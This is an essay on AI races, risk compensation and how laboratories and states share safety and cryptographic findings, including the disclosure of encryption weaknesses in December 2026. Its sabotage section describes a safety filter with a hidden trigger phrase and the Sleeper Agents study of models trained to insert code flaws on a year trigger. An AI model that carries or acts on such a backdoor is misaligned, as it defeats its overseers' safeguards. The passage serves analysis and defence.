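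The condition concerns danger, which may grow faster than speed. If danger grows with the square of speed, a developer needs to go only 41 per cent faster to cancel out a technique that halves the danger. The response also includes what competitors do, so if one laboratory speeds up and its rivals follow, the danger they add counts too.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory can develop AI cautiously or fast, and will choose to go fast if that adds no more than 5 percentage points of risk a year.

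| | Danger if cautious | Danger if fast | Choice | Danger after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | 2% | 10% | Cautious | 2% |
| Technique halves the danger | 1% | 5% | Fast | 5% |
| Better technique quarters it | 0.5% | 2.5% | Fast | 2.5% |
| Best technique cuts it to an eighth | 0.25% | 1.25% | Fast | 1.25% |

Without any technique, going fast adds 8 points of danger, which is more than this laboratory will accept. With a technique that halves the danger, going fast adds only 4 points, so the laboratory speeds up and ends with two and a half times the danger it started with. Even the technique that quarters the danger leaves the laboratory slightly more dangerous than it was at the start, and only the best technique makes it safer.

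If the laboratory had already been going fast, every technique would have reduced the danger, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 or 1.25. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to control it. In the model, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety improvements when the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions. A hostile rival that is close behind may already be willing to deploy those versions, which leaves it less room to become more reckless.

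A small safety improvement may therefore do more good at a reckless company than at a careful one. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents another model by Trager and colleagues, explains why. Companies that care little about safety may already be getting as much performance as they can, so a safety method can't lead them to push harder, but it can lead companies that have been holding back to do so.

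Modeling Cooperation also warns against expecting the worst. Risk compensation usually removes only part of a safeguard's benefit, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Competition can remove all of it, but danger increases overall only under assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. The example of the invented laboratory relies on one such assumption, that the laboratory can only be cautious or fast. A laboratory that could speed up gradually would probably respond less sharply.

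Helping only the more careful competitor doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make a race safer if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

What a safety method does may matter as much as how well it works. In the simplest version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that gets ahead of safety research faces a constant rate of disaster. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development. Suppose a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Lasting restraint is possible only if the disaster rate is at least 1 − *g*, and racing is no longer an equilibrium once the rate exceeds 2(1 − *g*).

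If *g* is 0.5, those thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A method that lowers the disaster rate from 0.8 to 0.4 puts it below the lower threshold, so the firms can no longer sustain restraint. But if shared research raises *g* to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms can then sustain restraint even at a disaster rate of 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Sharing a way to survive reckless development could therefore encourage recklessness, while sharing research that helps safety keep up with capability could make waiting worthwhile.

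The table sets out what these models imply for three kinds of sharing.

| What a rival learns | Tends to lower the danger if | Tends to raise the danger if |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the other side is | Luck matters a lot, or the two are far apart | A small lead decides the race and the two are close |
| Whether the other side has slowed down | News travels fast and each would follow the other | Trust is moderate and each waits for the other to go first |
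| How to make AI safer | The improvement is large, or the rival is already going as fast as it can | The improvement is small and only fear of accidents holds the rival back |

### Whether AI is a race at all

These models assume there is a contest worth winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the usual view of that contest, held by supporters of racing, that whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first could dominate everyone else. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.

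On that view, the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, although both do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control over AI, misuse and nuclear war. That alone doesn't change the best choice, since a country that holds back while the other races still gets 0.

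Their doubts about the prize matter more. A country with slightly better AI may not be able to dominate its rival, particularly if the rival has nuclear weapons. A long lead is also hard to keep, because the rival can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. If racing alone were worth, say, only 2.5 points, a country would do best to hold back whenever it expected its rival to do the same. Each country would then mainly need reassurance that the other would hold back, which makes openness more useful.

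This kind of doubt is about what the winner gains, not how much a small lead determines who wins. If the winner gains less, losing does less harm, which amounts to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and lower enmity always reduces the danger there. But if Washington and Beijing both believe that the winner will dominate the loser, they may behave as the racing models predict even if that belief is wrong.

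Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon achieves little if the developer feels it has to release the model anyway. A shared test is worth more when it comes with an agreement about what to do if a model fails. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

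Stafford and Trager describe one such bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain can be self-enforcing if the laggard gains more from the shared knowledge than from racing. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the laggard is neither too close behind nor too far behind.

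### Sabotage, misplaced trust and secrecy

The side that shares may lose some of its lead, and it may also receive something harmful in return. Bucknall and colleagues count sabotage among the risks of cooperation, and it has already happened in free software. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they added a back door that could have given an attacker control of a vast number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it only because he investigated why logging in was taking half a second too long. A laboratory that accepted a rival's improvements to shared safety software would have to check them for similar sabotage.

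The receiver has a similar problem. Suppose a Chinese laboratory adopts an American filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter might be built to let through any request that contains a secret phrase. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 100 billion billion phrases, so the laboratory can't try them all. Further training may not remove such a trigger either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The standard safety training they tried afterwards didn't reliably remove this behaviour.

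A safety filter shared in good faith can also mislead the receiver. A filter that works well on English requests to an American model may miss dangerous requests in Chinese, or fail on a model built differently. If the receiver trusts the new filter and removes its own slower checks, it ends up less safe than before. It can reduce this risk by keeping its old checks until it has tested the filter on its own models, though that delays the benefit.

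Withholding safety knowledge can also be dangerous. If a government learns that its rival has a safety method and won't share it, it may suspect that the rival is about to deploy something powerful. Fear of a secret German programme helped start the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of such a bomb seriously, said after the war that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Secrecy and haste can also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, makes public debate about the risks harder and takes time and money away from safety research.

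### How laboratories respond to cheaper safety

There is little evidence on how real laboratories respond when safety becomes easier to achieve. To measure their response, a researcher would need to know how fast a laboratory would have developed its models without a new safety method, and how dangerous those models would have been at that pace. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

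Laboratories often use better safeguards to release more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped OpenAI launch ChatGPT, and Anthropic's extra safeguards let it offer Fable 5 to the public while it kept Mythos 5 for selected defenders. In both cases, the safeguards gave many more people access to a powerful model. That fits risk compensation, but it doesn't show that total danger rose, and those people also got the benefits of the model.

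Experiments can isolate the response better, though only in people who don't run laboratories. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but it also built up a risk for the person who made it, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. People's choices were affected by the size of the risk, what their opponent did, how they had begun, and fear of falling behind. If laboratories behave in the same way, their response to a safety method will depend partly on whether they think they are losing. However, unsafe choices in the experiment endangered only the person who made them, while unsafe AI development can also endanger others.

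The heads of the leading companies say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so", according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In September Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. If they mean it, a shared safety method would be less likely to make them speed up, but none has promised to slow down alone.

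## Deciding what to tell whom, and in what order

Even a laboratory that slows down has to decide what to do with what it already knows. It can publish a finding or keep it secret, but it can also tell some people before others, or ask for something in return. Six arrangements cover most of the possibilities:

1. Open publication: the finder tells everyone at once, without conditions.
2. Home government first: the finder tells its own state before anyone else.
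3. Allies first: the home state tells chosen partners before the rest of the world.
4. Reciprocal exchange: each side hands over a finding because the other hands over something of similar value.
5. Release through a neutral body: the finder gives the knowledge to a group that answers to neither side, and the group decides who learns it and when.
6. Sharing in return for commitments: the recipient gets the knowledge by promising to behave in a certain way, such as accepting inspections.

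| Arrangement | Who gains most | Who waits | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | People no government would brief | Nobody | Attackers use the finding before defenders can make repairs |
| Home government first | The home state's defenders and spies | Every other country | The state exploits the finding instead of fixing the problem, or loses control of it |
| Allies first | Close intelligence partners | Neutral and rival countries | A partner leaks it |
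| Reciprocal exchange | States with good research of their own | States with nothing to offer | Neither side can tell what the other is holding back |
| Neutral body | Users everywhere | Everyone outside the body, for a time | One side distrusts the members, or their activity gives the secret away |
| Commitments | Countries that lack the technology | Countries that refuse the terms | The recipient breaks its promise and keeps the knowledge |

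In a reciprocal exchange, countries can bargain if they have something others need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories, because foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that countries would share viruses and that manufacturers using them would set aside vaccines or provide other help. A country without an AI laboratory has less leverage than Indonesia had, because it has little to withhold.

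A finder can also handle different parts of a finding differently. For example, householders need to know that some locks are faulty and which ones, but not how to pick them.

### The weaknesses announced on 5 December 2026

The web's encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as the factoring problem behind RSA. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand future quantum computers.

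The companies are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Although they see no immediate threat to the public, they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

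Others learned of the problem in stages. Private conversations between the laboratories and the government began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies issued a public warning that named no company (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). Eight large American technology companies backed the warning after private briefings (Political Wire, 2026, *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

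| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and CAISI, the US testing centre | The laboratories were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| By 2 December | Other large American companies, including Cloudflare | Undisclosed details |
| By 3 December | Britain's cyber agency | The discovery was new and valid, and apparently which algorithms it affected |
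| 2 to 5 December | Everyone else | Some algorithms in use have weaknesses, and post-quantum methods are the remedy |

So the details went to the home government and then to at least one ally, while the warning went to everybody.

Anthropic had handled two earlier sets of findings differently. In July its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital messages, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publishing them endangered nobody, and it let outsiders check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can confirm it.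 For the December findings, outsiders can rely only on the word of the companies and the agencies they briefed.

Anthropic released the other set of results through something close to a neutral body, a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On 16 November it gave several CIRG members the results, which were about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic published them two weeks later, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. CIRG judged that the attack in the results would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best attacks already known, and it recommended that everyone continue moving to the new standards.

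Even this release caused alarm. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) writes that when the panel suddenly appeared online with a promise of a statement, people took it as evidence of a catastrophe. She concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

The panel's neutrality also has limits. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly at American and European institutions and none at a Chinese one. Beijing has historical reasons to be wary of neutral experts in cryptography. For decades the CIA, at first jointly with West German intelligence, secretly owned Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments.

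### The reported request to pause

According to Faisal, the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency is considering tighter restrictions. On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

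Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the research. Pausing the research would help less if China were already close to finding the same thing. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding a weakness itself before defenders have replaced the algorithm, and continued American research adds a separate 15 per cent chance of theft. A pause would cut the total risk from 23.5 to 10 per cent. If the rival's own chance were 60 per cent, a pause would only cut the total risk from 66 to 60 per cent.

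Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that the research should continue (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that finders must be careful about disclosing anything that threatens systems in use, especially while others need time to respond, but she doesn't see this as a reason to slow discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

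History partly supports her. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly invented a method essentially the same as RSA, and three MIT researchers reinvented it in 1977. But a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret much longer. IBM's engineers knew of it in 1974, made their own cipher resistant to it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Outsiders published it only around 1990. AI will probably shorten such delays, since two companies working separately have just found weaknesses within months.

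A pause would also stop the laboratories from testing the post-quantum methods that billions of devices are moving to, and a flaw is much easier to fix before they switch than afterwards. For this reason, Green argued in July that there could not be "a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If theft is the main worry, the government could ask for better security around the research before asking anyone to stop it.

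### What other countries are owed

European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms, and he expected crucial information to arrive late. The European Union had already waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, which it got in September (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

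Anthropic and OpenAI didn't create the weaknesses, but they may have made a bank in Brazil worse off by telling the NSA about them without telling the bank. That gives the companies a stronger duty to the bank than a bystander would have. The NSA's work includes reading foreign communications. If the weaknesses affect the bank, the agency could record its encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical.

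If the US government standardised the affected algorithms and encouraged the world to use them, it may have its own duty to warn users in other countries, just as a carmaker that discovers faulty brakes should warn drivers abroad as well as at home.

The duty does not extend to revealing the method of attack. The Brazilian bank needs the name of the algorithm to know which systems to replace first. Defenders of secrecy can reply that attackers who learn the name will know where to look. A Chinese laboratory that knew which algorithm had failed could use its own models to search for the flaw. Similarly, after Hiroshima every physicist knew that an atomic bomb could work, which had been one of the most valuable secrets.

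This is a good reason to delay naming the algorithms, but the delay can't last long enough for everyone to replace their encryption. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, while replacing encryption throughout a country takes years. Britain expects its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse did not change that date. The companies that made the discovery plan to finish more than three years earlier. That may be because they are more attractive targets, but a bank in São Paulo can't tell which deadline to follow.

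Some foreign governments will also doubt the advice because of who gives it. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports fears that Europe will have to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of its digital security. In 2006 NIST standardised a random-number generator that NSA staff had helped write. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents suggested the NSA had put a back door in it. The advice to adopt post-quantum methods is easier to trust because independent cryptographers give it too.

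### When word gets out before the fix

Secrecy can also fail before any government uses it. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) says security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

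The leak exposed every country at once, but a website owner in Lagos could install the fix in the same hour as one in London. Encryption is harder to repair because both ends of a connection have to change, and some of the equipment is old or hard to reach. An early leak of the December findings could therefore do lasting damage, particularly in countries that had not started to switch.

People who find software flaws often tell whoever can repair the most machines, which can include foreign companies. In 2017, Google's researchers warned Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in its processors. Intel then told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. It had not yet told the US government when the government learned of the flaws from the press in January 2018. American critics worried that the Chinese government might have found out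 first. Telling Alibaba early made sense for protecting users, since it ran a vast number of servers, but the approach relied on every recipient to keep the secret. That would be harder today because Chinese companies must report flaws in their products to the state.

### Atoms for Peace and Chips for Peace

Atoms for Peace, the best-known attempt to share dangerous knowledge in return for commitments, began with President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but the United States supplied most of its help directly, offering dozens of countries reactors, fuel and training in return for promises to use them only for peaceful purposes.

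India showed how such a promise can fail. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, both for peaceful purposes but without international inspections. American laboratories also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its word.

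Critics conclude that the programme spread the knowledge needed for weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller counters that although a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, it also makes a secret effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. The inspections that grew out of Eisenhower's proposal are part of the reason.

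Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, adapted the idea in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He proposed that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own most advanced AI to protect public safety, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and stopping countries outside the agreement from undercutting it, for example by controlling chip exports. Amodei had a similar bargain in mind when he compared his coalition of democracies to Atoms for Peace.

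Access to computing power suits such a bargain better than knowledge does, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer that breaks its promises, whereas nobody could take back the nuclear physics India had learned. That ability also makes the offer less attractive, since members would risk a repeat of the June shutdown. O'Keefe's plan starts with allies, whereas Eisenhower also addressed his offer to the main rival.

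This kind of bargain would work badly for the December findings. The United States could tell China which algorithms are weak in return for a promise not to exploit them, but neither government could check whether the other was secretly reading its messages.

### Niels Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the fullest case for telling everyone. He had worked on the atomic bomb during the war, and in 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about it before using it. They refused, and agreed to have his contacts investigated in case he leaked information to the Russians. On 9 June 1950, just over nine months after the first Soviet nuclear test, he set out his argument in an open letter to the United Nations. It runs roughly as follows:

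1. No country can keep major scientific knowledge to itself for long.
2. Weapons based on that knowledge threaten everyone, so no country can make itself safe just by being stronger.
3. Countries can control such weapons only if they can check on each other, which is impossible while they keep their industries and armies secret.
4. Secrecy also makes each country suspect the worst of the others.

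Bohr concluded that openness had to come before disarmament, and that a country with a lead should offer it first because its offer would carry the most weight. He wanted every country to open up, including about its military preparations, which is much more than a laboratory does when it publishes its own results.

The Soviet test supports the first premise, though espionage helped Moscow build its bomb. The third premise has also held up well. Spy satellites later gave each superpower a view of the other's missiles that neither would have granted willingly, and the arms treaties of 1972 relied on those satellites. But Bohr had no answer for a government that refused to open up. The Korean War began 16 days after his letter, and Stalin showed no interest in letting foreigners inspect Soviet factories.

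Bohr's argument is weaker for knowledge that people can use immediately. Someone who understood how an atomic bomb worked in 1950 still needed uranium or plutonium, which took a huge industrial effort to produce, but someone who downloads a method for breaking an encryption algorithm may need only computers. Publishing the method would remove suspicion between Washington and Beijing but expose everyone still using the algorithm. His argument is stronger for knowledge that mainly helps defenders and for facts about what each side's AI can do, although the race models show that revealing those facts can backfire when rivals are closely matched.

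### What American law lets researchers share

American policy on university science is close to Bohr's. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires controls on federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify that research. The government should not restrict unclassified work unless a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

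The export regulations exempt fundamental research only if the researchers intend to publish their results, so a company that keeps a discovery secret loses the exemption. If the regulations control the withheld methods as code-breaking technology, Anthropic might need a licence to explain them to a single trustworthy cryptographer in Brazil, though it would need none once it had published them.

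Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed going much further in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, and would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations. Wilful violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The main prohibitions do not distinguish safety research from other research, so an American could commit a crime by helping a Chinese laboratory make its model refuse to design weapons. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have made no progress since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

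### A scientist, a company or a state

Scientists usually understand a discovery best, and they have sometimes decided for themselves whether to publish. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged other physicists to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American physicists later withheld some results, including measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurements, relied on scarce heavy water instead. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

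If scientists with the same dangerous finding each decide alone whether to publish it, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If ten laboratories have such a finding and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent.

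A company can control what its own staff publish, and it knows how well it guards its models. But it also sells those models, so announcing that they can weaken the internet's encryption advertises their power. Anthropic and OpenAI tell the public that their discovery is serious but not an immediate danger, and customers largely have to trust them on that.

A state can brief hospitals, banks and armies, and has intelligence about what its rivals already know. But it answers mainly to its own citizens and may want to use the weakness itself. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Such secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct, because the people who would object don't know about them.

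None of the three should decide alone when a finding affects systems worldwide. The finder could report it to its government and to a panel of outside cryptographers at the same time. The names of the algorithms would then become public on a set date unless both the government and the panel agreed to wait. Software researchers already use such deadlines. Google's Project Zero generally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Encryption would need a longer period, and the panel would need members from more countries than CIRG has now. Congress would probably have to write the deadline into law, because a company that has seen the government shut down Anthropic's models would find it hard to insist on one.
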